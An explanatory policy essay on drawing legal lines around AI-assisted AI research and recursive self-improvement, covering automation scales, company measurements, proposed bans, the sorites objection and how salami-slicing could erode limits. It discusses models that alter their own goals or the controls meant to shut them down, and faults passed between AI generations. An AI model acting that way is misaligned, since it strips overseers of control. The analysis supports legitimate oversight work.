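# Drawing lines on AI-assisted AI research: the continuum objection, salami-slicing and graded limits

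## AI help in AI research, and the limits proposed on it

AI-assisted AI research is research and engineering on artificial intelligence in which AI systems do some of the work. They may do as little as finish a line of code that a programmer has begun, or as much as carry out a whole project, from the first experiment to the written result. Recursive self-improvement, or self-improvement for short, goes further. AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the American AI company Anthropic defined the term strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet".

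Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and politicians have proposed banning or restricting AI self-improvement while leaving ordinary AI assistance legal. They worry that research that runs without people might move faster than people can check it, and that an AI system with hidden faults could pass those faults on to the systems it builds. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe the second danger as a cycle in which each faulty generation is more capable than the last. Critics of the proposed bans answer that AI assistance grows in small steps with no natural break, so any line drawn across it is arbitrary. Judging this objection requires knowing what AI does in research laboratories today and what the proposals would forbid.

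### Epoch AI's scale

The fullest public list of AI research tasks comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI modelled it on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks and that economists use to estimate how a new technology will affect jobs. O\*NET itself is too coarse to describe AI research. Under the occupation closest to an AI researcher, the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI engineer does in a day. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists over sixty tasks specific to this work, in six categories. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same list and gives the categories short names: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They follow the course of a project, from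 choosing what to work on to reporting the results.

Epoch AI's staff then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they thought current AI systems automate it. One of the tasks, looking after a training run, helps illustrate the ratings. A large AI model learns during a training run, in which thousands of chips may work through data for weeks. Chips fail, bad data slips in, and the model's error rate can suddenly climb, so somebody has to watch the run, notice problems and fix them. The middle column below condenses Epoch AI's wording, and the right column illustrates it with examples that are not Epoch AI's.

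| Level | Epoch AI's description | The same task, watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the charts, finds the fault and restarts the run |
| 1 | Marginal: handy now and then, but the work stays as it was | The engineer sometimes asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists: a real speed-up on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the night's logs; the engineer checks the summary and does the rest |
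| 3 | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls | AI traces the fault to a batch of data and drafts a repair; the engineer tells it where to look and chooses the remedy |
| 4 | Leads: AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy, looks in from time to time and approves the repairs |
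| 5 | Autonomous: end to end, with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run healthy for weeks and nobody looks |

Decisions in the middle of the job pass from the person to the AI between levels 3 and 4, and the supervisor is removed between levels 4 and 5. Both changes can be gradual. An engineer who checks in hourly in March and weekly in June may find it hard to say when one level became the next. Level 4 also requires less of the supervisor than it may seem to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise, correct and approve work, as the definition requires, without understanding it.

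Each task has its own rating, so a company has a range of levels, and a rule based on these ratings would have to state which tasks count and how many. The answer would also depend on how finely the work is divided into tasks. Epoch AI sensibly split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, but another group could divide the work differently and get other totals. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and also cautions that its list is based on how people do research now. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings if they can share information in other ways, and they might make progress by a route that is not on the list.

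### Where the companies stand

Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and Claude did not work with full autonomy on any part that the company measured.

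According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It grouped them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude therefore rated its own share of the work, on a scale that its creators consider subjective. The direction of the change is hard to doubt, but its size is less certain. If a lot of work sits just below the border between levels 3 and 4, a modest improvement in the model or slightly more lenient grading can move much of it to level 4 at once.

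There is little outside confirmation so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Anthropic also plans to bring evaluators from several outside organisations into the company to check measurements such as the 26%.

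OpenAI publishes different quantities from Anthropic, and they cannot be converted into Anthropic's. Its September report compares the hours agents run with the hours staff work. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues, citing a second OpenAI report, put the ratio at 5.7 by November. Running time measures how much the staff use agents, but it is little evidence of who is in charge, since one researcher can direct ten agents closely or leave a single agent unsupervised.

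Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives OpenAI's November figures on success rates. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the job in the table above, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These results vary too much between tasks to describe automation at OpenAI as a single level. People still step in often on longer work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

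OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI writes that, for now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce.

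Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, likewise find that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other function. Their summary reads too much into the rise to 26%, treating it as a sign that companies increasingly leave safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents. A person still approves the result at level 4, and they write in the body of the report that people make the consequential decisions. They have better evidence in a single Anthropic project, where AI agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful contribution was choosing the direction. A company-wide average can hide projects of that kind.

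### The proposed limits

The oldest of these proposals comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. In a 2024 consensus statement, the participants ruled out any AI system that can replicate itself or make itself more capable "without explicit human approval and assistance". If only approval were required, a system could do all the work once a manager had signed a form. The assistance requirement means that people must also contribute something, though the statement does not specify how much, and a researcher who types one line of instructions has arguably assisted. Bodkin and colleagues read the principle more strictly, holding that approval means nothing unless the people who give it understand what they are approving. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits: "I myself barely look at raw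 code anymore". On their reading, a laboratory could breach the principle at level 4, or conceivably at level 3, even if a person signed off every result.

In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, announced a Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September 2026. He gave CNBC a summary before introducing the bill. According to the summary, as relayed in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the act would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, on their own, change their basic goals or the controls meant to contain them or shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency has approved the activity, making it a moratorium followed by licensing. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of the most advanced models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory.

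The summary does not define "recursively self-improve", although the whole prohibition depends on that term. The wording is also a problem because the ban applies to a model, whereas improvement at a laboratory comes from models, staff, computing power and money together. If Claude writes most of the code that trains the next Claude, and engineers approve it, one could say that the model improves itself or that Anthropic improves its model with a very good tool. A court would need the statute to specify which description applies.

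Other calls from the same weeks leave others to decide where to draw the line. On 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society published a civil-society statement asking for a common threshold with independent verification. Four days later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, took up a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wrote for the institute that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of" self-improvement until research has made it safe. A limit on use is weaker than a ban, and the wording implies that the companies are already using self-improvement.

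The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also asked nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). He was speaking on 30 November 2026 (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can*) to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. Burnham stated this as a principle and attached no measure to it. He relied on work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the figures Woollacott reports from it concern hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling every five months or less.

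In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports on a separate group of American and British bills that would ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Legislators who take this approach don't have to distinguish between ways of doing research, but they do have to define superintelligence, which is no easier.

### Four terms for kinds of line

Legal writers distinguish bright lines from standards. A bright line, such as a minimum driving age, is a rule that depends on one easily checked fact. A standard depends on case-by-case judgement, as when a court decides whether a driver took "reasonable" care. The 2024 statement and Burnham's principle are standards, and so is Khanna's ban unless the bill defines its key terms by checkable facts.

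A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a duty or a ban begins, such as the legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood. Blood alcohol is also a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is really about, in this case the driver's ability to drive. The signatories of the September civil-society statement want a threshold but do not specify its value. If a law applied once AI led half of a company's research tasks, half would be the threshold and the share of tasks would be the proxy for the loss of human control. Some authors would measure computing power instead. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements without proposing values that would trigger a limit. Companies' safety policies do, however, contain thresholds.

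Basing a limit on a proxy makes it clearer but somewhat less relevant to the danger. In a 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it.

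People who want to ban AI self-improvement do not yet agree on what the ban would cover. Under Anthropic's definition of June 2026, self-improvement begins when AI develops its successor with full autonomy, which means level 5 on Epoch AI's scale for every task the job requires. No company reports having reached that point. But in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". OpenAI has also written that a weaker form could occur "even while people remain involved". A ban using the first definition would restrain nobody today, while one using the second might already cover work that the companies regard as ordinary engineering. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security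 and Technology, a non-profit, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. On Epoch AI's scale, the question is at which level, and on how many of the tasks, permitted help becomes illegal.

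## The objection that no single step turns assistance into self-improvement

Critics of a ban on AI self-improvement often argue that nobody can justify a line between permitted assistance and banned self-improvement, because no single step turns one into the other. This continuum objection is a sorites argument, named after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. In the original puzzle, traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC, one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap never seems to make it one. If you repeat the step often enough, it follows that no amount of sand is a heap.

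### The argument on a scale of 300 steps

The argument runs in two directions. Upward, it starts from something everyone would permit:

1. Code completion is ordinary assistance, so the law should allow it.
2. Raising one research task by one automation level never turns ordinary assistance into self-improvement.
3. Therefore a fully autonomous research loop is ordinary assistance too, and the law should allow it.

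Downward, it starts from the thing that supporters of a ban most want to stop:

1. A fully autonomous research loop is self-improvement, so the law should ban it.
2. Lowering one research task by one automation level never turns self-improvement into ordinary assistance.
3. Therefore code completion is self-improvement too, and the law should ban it.

Epoch AI's scale has five steps for each task. With its task list rounded down to sixty, that makes 300 single-step changes between a laboratory that uses no AI and one that AI runs alone. One change might be that AI starts summarising the overnight logs from a training run, which an engineer used to read in full. Another, much later, might be that the engineer stops checking in on Fridays. Neither looks like the start of self-improvement, and the same seems true of almost any other change.

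Anthropic's August figures measure shares of its work rather than Epoch AI's tasks, but if they applied to sixty equal tasks, the company would already have taken between 178 and 196 of the 300 steps.

The steps also have no fixed order, since a laboratory can automate its tasks in any sequence. Sixty tasks with six possible levels each give about 5 × 10⁴⁶ combinations. After 150 steps, one laboratory might have thirty tasks at level 5 and thirty at level 0, while another has every task at level 2 or 3. Most people would regard these as very different situations, so anyone drawing a line has to decide which tasks matter as well as how many steps are too many.

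The two arguments share a premise. If raising a task by one step never turns assistance into self-improvement, then lowering it by one step never turns self-improvement into assistance, because reversing such a step would turn assistance into self-improvement. One can use this premise to "prove" both that the autonomous loop is ordinary assistance and that code completion is self-improvement. Anyone who thinks that the autonomous loop is plainly self-improvement and that code completion plainly is not must therefore reject the premise as it stands, even without knowing at which step it fails.

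### Two claims and three theories of vagueness

People who raise the continuum objection often conflate the claim that there is no fact about where assistance ends and self-improvement begins with the claim that no choice of boundary can be justified. The first claim is about the meaning of a word, and philosophers have studied such claims closely. The second is about what lawmakers have reason to do, and it does not follow from the first.

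Three main theories explain what goes wrong in a sorites argument. In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson argued that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, self-improvement begins at a particular step, perhaps the 217th. The way people use a word fixes its boundary, but the pattern of use is too complicated for anyone to work out exactly where the boundary is. Someone who correctly guessed 217 would only have been lucky, because they would have made the same guess if slightly different usage had put the boundary at 218. The shared premise is then false, and it seems true because nobody can identify the step that refutes it.

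Kit Fine developed a different answer, supervaluationism, in his 1975 paper *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. Fine considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise, meaning every way that leaves the clear cases unchanged. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "self-improvement" run from step 180 to step 300. "There is a step at which self-improvement begins" is true, because it holds on every cut-off. "Self-improvement begins at step 217" is neither true nor false, because it holds on only one. The premise that no step ever makes the difference is false, because it fails on every cut-off.

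Degree theories allow statements to be partly true, with truth values between 0 and 1. Suppose that "this is ordinary assistance" is completely true at the bottom of the staircase and that its truth value falls by 1/300 at each step. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, which many degree theorists use, when the second half of an "if … then" statement is less true than the first, the whole statement's truth value is 1 minus the difference. So "if step 100 is ordinary assistance, then step 101 is too" has a truth value of 299/300, or about 0.997. Each of these statements is nearly completely true, which explains the argument's appeal. But the argument uses 300 of them and the shortfalls add up, so the conclusion can have a truth value of 0.

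Each theory has a problem. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary talk could fix a boundary as exact as Williamson's. Fine has to accept that a boundary exists although no particular place is the boundary, and degree theorists replace a vague word with numbers that seem too exact. But it hardly matters for the continuum objection which theory is right, because none of them implies that the lack of a visible boundary means there is no difference between the two ends. Williamson holds that the boundary exists but is hidden. Fine holds that the clear cases stay clear however we make the word precise. Degree theorists hold that the small differences between neighbouring cases add up to a complete difference between code completion and the autonomous loop.

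A philosopher can accept the conclusion of a sorites argument. In 1979 Peter Unger used one to argue that there are no tables or chairs. A critic who argues in the same way that there is no self-improvement would also have to deny that there are heaps, adults and most other things, so the argument is a poor objection to one particular law.

### What is left of the objection

Lawmakers need a reason to draw a line, and they would like a separate reason to put it at one step rather than the next. Two people who want to meet have good reason to fix a time even though nothing favours noon over 12:01. If research at the top of the staircase is dangerous and research at the bottom is not, lawmakers have a reason to draw a line somewhere between them, even if they have no reason to prefer step 217 to step 218. Fine's theory offers them some guidance, since any cut-off that doesn't reclassify the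 clear cases is an acceptable way of making the word precise.

But the unclear region may be very wide. It makes no difference whether a ban starts at step 217 or 218, but a ban at step 180 would require Anthropic to stop work it already does, and one at step 300 would not. People who agree that there should be a line can still be 120 steps apart on where to put it, and the philosophy of vagueness cannot settle that disagreement.

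A strict definition could remove the vagueness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, separates AI R&D automation, the growing delegation of research work to AI, from recursive self-improvement, the full automation of the process with no human intervention. Anthropic's June definition is about as strict. Such definitions put a sharp boundary at the 300th step, but a company could then stay within the law by keeping one employee to approve one memo. The danger also begins before the last step. The Institute notes that each generation of AI has more influence on the next as AI systems take over more of the work. A ban that used such a definition would therefore probably come too late.

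Other doubts about where to draw the line depend on facts outside the sorites argument, such as whether companies would evade it in small steps and whether the effects of automation jump at some point.

### The exchange over the Global Call

The objection came up in public soon after the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal issued in September 2025 as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, started the appeal with two partner organisations, and more than 200 former heads of state, Nobel laureates and other prominent people signed it. They asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The campaign did not endorse any specific red line and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

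In the comments on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why the campaign's examples left out superintelligence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA answered that the systems that come before it also needed a red line, and that the one on self-improvement was meant for them. The reader then asked what a line on self-improvement would mean in practice, since laboratories already used AI to write code, evaluate models and help design hardware, and even ordinary training could be seen as a kind of self-improvement. A line at full autonomy would allow all this, the reader said, but a person who merely rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions might not slow the system down much. The remaining option was to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is and set a cut-off at "only somewhat autonomous", but the reader doubted that even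 a good measure would do more than delay superintelligence.

This is a better objection than the sorites argument. The reader argues that a strict line catches too little and a loose one too much, with no obvious place to stop in between, but does not claim that assistance and self-improvement are the same. The reader suggested drawing the line on what AI can do, for instance on its score in long real-world tasks such as running a small business. That might well be a closer measure of the danger, but scores also rise in small steps, so the question of where to put the line would remain.

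Another critic saw no "Schelling threshold", meaning a point so obvious that people would settle on it without negotiating. Segerie accepted this and replied that people should create a threshold where none exists, since otherwise they may drift into superintelligence without noticing a moment to stop. He compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where by his account the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. "You could have added a zero or removed one," he wrote. "I don't care." He cared that a threshold existed, and he wanted a technical body to set the exact values and revise them as the science changed.

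Segerie's figure is about right for damage to a reactor core and much too lax for airliners, but his point does not depend on it. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that engineers can estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas nobody can yet calculate the chance that a laboratory at step 200 will lose control of its research. Engineering limits can therefore apply to the danger itself, but a line on AI research has to use a proxy, and lawmakers have to defend the choice of proxy as well as the number.

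One of Segerie's examples of a precise line illustrates such a proxy. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" level for self-improvement, which AI reaches if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. At that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The choice of a fifth rather than a quarter is arbitrary. But the line measures the speed of progress, not position on the automation scale, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

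### The interviews with researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field and colleagues asked whether there were any red lines for automated AI research, which they defined as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments when crossed. In some interviews they also asked about a treaty under which AI systems could not copy or improve themselves autonomously.

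Most participants expected the gradual course that the sorites argument assumes. Seventeen described AI that first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" that somebody would one day try self-improvement and get it working, and expected something much more gradual. Most participants still considered automated AI research a serious risk. These researchers did not conclude that the end of the process was harmless because each stage was close to the one before.

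The participants were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. Field and colleagues call the main one the specification problem. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes roughly what people fear, but it is hard to measure. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but an AI system could reach that score without being dangerous, or become dangerous without reaching it. One forecasting researcher described this trade-off by saying that concrete red lines become decoupled from the risk.

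The specification problem would remain even if the sorites argument were fully answered. If AI progress came in a few huge and obvious jumps, lawmakers would still need a measurable proxy for the danger, and that proxy would still be imperfect. A proxy that misses one dangerous case in twenty might be good enough for a ban, while one that misses half would not. The interviews contain no evidence about how large the errors would be.

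Some participants raised practical objections. One company researcher thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening. A third participant thought timing posed a dilemma, since an early line would block useful work and a late one would be useless. A former company researcher spoke in favour of crude rules, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule can't be adjusted to circumstances, which makes it crude but also prevents people from arguing their way around it.

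These interviews can show which objections well-informed people raise, but not how common those objections are. Only about one in seven of the people invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the group probably thinks about the subject far more than most AI researchers do. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

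The paper's conclusion is also somewhat stronger than its findings. It describes researchers as sceptical of red lines and as preferring transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. But participants were split on red lines, and only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Someone can want both more reporting and a ban, and a regulator would need the reports to enforce a ban.

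The interviews are more than a year old, and opinion may have changed. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The signatories evidently believe some limit on speed could be workable, but they did not propose where to set it.

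### The search for a difference in kind

The objection would be much weaker if there were a natural break between assistance and self-improvement. Field reports that researchers disagree about whether there is one. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Others thought AI still needed a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Field describes this as a disagreement over whether groundbreaking ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do.

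There is some evidence for a break at this point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and abandoning failed approaches. A law could draw its line there and permit AI to carry out experiments but not to choose them. However, the experiment tested only one set of agents, in mid-2026. If later models gradually get better at choosing experiments, the break will disappear. AI has already designed every experiment in one of Anthropic's projects.

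A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), uses a similar distinction in a five-level scheme for regulating self-improvement. The first level is ordinary research assistance, the second is AI that optimises towards a fixed goal, and the third is AI that proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure. A regulator could often tell these three apart by looking at what the AI does. The fourth level is AI that carries out "most" of the development process, which the regulator would again have to judge by counting tasks.

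Other writers draw the line later, at the point where a system redesigns itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones and train new models, from a "hard" form, in which an AI system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. One commenter replied that it was "more of a continuum than that", since Claude already writes much of the code that improves Claude, and asked how far out of the loop people had to be for it to count. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen also reserves the term for direct self-modification by a system that understands its own workings. Such a system might notice that its working memory is too small and enlarge it. An AI researcher studying a model it does not understand could notice the same fault and not know how to fix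 it.

Lermen may well be right that these are different in kind, but the difference does not help draw the line most supporters of a ban want. A law against only direct self-modification would permit a laboratory where AI did every task, as long as it trained successors in the usual way. The main worries about automated research would apply fully to that laboratory.

The most promising reply comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, where Jackson also asks which configurations of AI research call for stronger safeguards. Its page *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines self-improvement as a loop in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements. The test is whether the improvements feed back into the system making them, not how much of the work AI does.

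Suppose two companies are both at step 190 on the automation scale. At one, AI agents improve a customer-service model that the company never uses for research. At the other, the agents improve the model they run on, and the better agents begin the next round. The two companies differ under the institute's definition, and a regulator could check the difference by finding out which model does the research and what that research has changed. This gives lawmakers a reason to treat the companies differently even though they are at the same step.

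Applying the definition still requires a judgement of degree, because "meaningfully more capable" is vague. The leading companies already use their newest models to help build the next ones, so the loop exists today with people still in it. The institute writes that self-improvement is emerging at these companies and will probably not arrive in a single breakthrough. A rule based on the loop would therefore cover current practice unless it also specified how much of the loop people must control. It could also miss some dangers. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2018 draft, argues that many small improvements to hardware, learning and code could together produce a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion.

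When the Institute for Security and Technology started its programme on self-improvement in August 2026, it was still looking for thresholds. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that there were no agreed signals for when to monitor a system more closely, coordinate a response or pause development. These three responses need not all begin at the same step.

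## The objection that small steps defeat any limit

Someone can accept that lawmakers may draw an arbitrary line and still doubt that companies would stay within it. Companies stand to gain from exceeding any limit on AI-assisted research, and they can do it by salami-slicing, which means reaching a forbidden result through steps that are each too small to trigger the rule or a response. Because this objection is about incentives rather than the meaning of "self-improvement", it would apply even to a line that everyone thought was in the right place.

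### Four ways a line can fail

A law might ban any project to improve AI models in which AI agents run for more than 10,000 hours in total. A company could run its agents for 9,900 hours, just under the limit. It could split a 40,000-hour project into five projects of 8,000 hours, each starting from the model that the last one produced. It could run the same experiments but record the agents' hours as product testing, which the law does not count. Or it could persuade the regulator to raise the limit. If the regulator raises it by 20% a year, because agents have become cheaper and nothing has gone wrong, the limit passes 20,000 hours after four years.

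These do different kinds of damage. A company that stops at 9,900 hours obeys the law, just as a driver does at 69 miles an hour in a 70 zone. If research becomes dangerous only at 30,000 hours, the company has done what lawmakers wanted. If it becomes dangerous at 5,000, the limit was too high. Stopping short is more troubling when hours are a poor measure of danger. The company could switch to agents that get more done in each hour, and the danger would keep rising while the count stayed at 9,900.

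Splitting and redescription are worse, because the company does exactly what lawmakers meant to prevent and changes only the paperwork. AI research offers many opportunities for both, because projects in a laboratory have no natural borders. The output of one is often the input of the next, and a single experiment can both test a product and help improve the next model. When the limit itself is raised over time, the company stays within it every year without evasion, but the law ends up permitting twice as much as it did at the start.

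### Steps too small to punish

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term back to at least the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "like slices of salami".

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a child must have invented the tactic. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, since he is not yet "in" the water. He then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Next he wades back and forth, a little deeper each time, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

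Schelling was writing about states that threaten war to protect a border or an ally. Carrying out such a threat also hurts the state that made it, so no state goes to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across the border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it is not enforced, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. An opponent can find out by crossing the line slightly, calling it an accident if it meets resistance and otherwise treating it as a precedent for going further. Where there is no sharp division between minor and major offences, the opponent can begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and escalate from there.

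A laboratory could erode the 10,000-hour limit in this way. It might report that one project ran for 10,050 hours and blame a clerical error. If the regulator lets this pass, the laboratory could run its next project for 10,400 hours and point to the earlier case. A regulator whose only penalty is to close the laboratory will hesitate to use it over an extra 400 hours. Such a limit is harder to enforce because AI research has no natural dividing line.

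Maass modelled a state's decision to use salami tactics and found them more attractive when, among other things, retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely and the steps are easy to take. AI research may well meet these conditions. A company can change how it works before anyone outside finds out, and it may struggle to change back once the people who used to do a task have moved to other jobs.

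Schelling also wrote that salami tactics do not always work. A state that cannot answer every small violation can get a reputation for sometimes overreacting, which makes the next violation riskier. A regulator could likewise inspect a few projects at random and punish even small breaches heavily.

The defender can also choose a milder response. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Rather than attack, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until the troops withdrew, which they did. A regulator that can impose a daily fine has less reason to overlook a small violation than one that can only close the laboratory.

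### How the line itself moves

A limit can also fail without anyone planning it, unlike in Schelling's example, where the child knows that he wants to swim. Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) examines how this happens in law. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which one decision, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make another decision, which you oppose. This can happen even when the two decisions are clearly distinct. Volokh asks whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line between them, not whether somebody could.

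One of his mechanisms relies on people's limited attention. Most voters have little time for policy and prefer to spend it on large changes. Journalists would rather report something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series, and people who fight over a small change risk looking like extremists. News outlets would probably cover a proposal to allow unlimited use of AI agents in research, but not one to raise a limit from 10,000 hours to 12,000. The few people who cared about the smaller change would mostly work for the companies that wanted it.

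A first step can also make the next one cheaper. Volokh gives the example of a town voting on street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because of the cost. A vote on cameras with face recognition would fail, with 42% in favour. A vote on plain cameras would pass with 56%. But once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to the cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about something they oppose.

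Something similar could happen with research agents. To use its 10,000 hours, a laboratory has to build systems for starting the agents, recording what they do and checking the results. Once it has those systems, it can run 20,000 hours at little extra cost, and people who objected only because the system was expensive or untried would no longer have a reason to object. They might be right to change their minds, if the supervision has worked well. Volokh accepts that some people would call this kind of change learning and others would call it desensitisation.

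Laws also influence opinion. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably take the ban on it as evidence that it is dangerous, because legislators have presumably consulted experts. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects on which most people have no firm views, and AI research is one of those. If the law permits AI to lead half of a laboratory's research, many people will infer that this is safe.

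The permitted amount also changes what looks moderate. In an experiment that Volokh cites, people chose a cheap camera and a mid-range one equally often. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Automating three quarters of research might look extreme while the limit is a quarter, but it might look like a compromise once the limit is a half and some companies are asking for no limit.

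These mechanisms can also make rules stricter. Many of Volokh's examples involve restrictions that grow, such as gun registration leading to confiscation. A company could similarly argue that a modest cap on AI research would make a total ban easier later, and legislators who like the cap might vote against it because they fear the ban. Volokh explains how a limit could slip but doesn't show how often this happens. He did not try to prove his case from history, because it is generally very hard to tell whether an earlier legal change caused a later one.

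### The self-torturer

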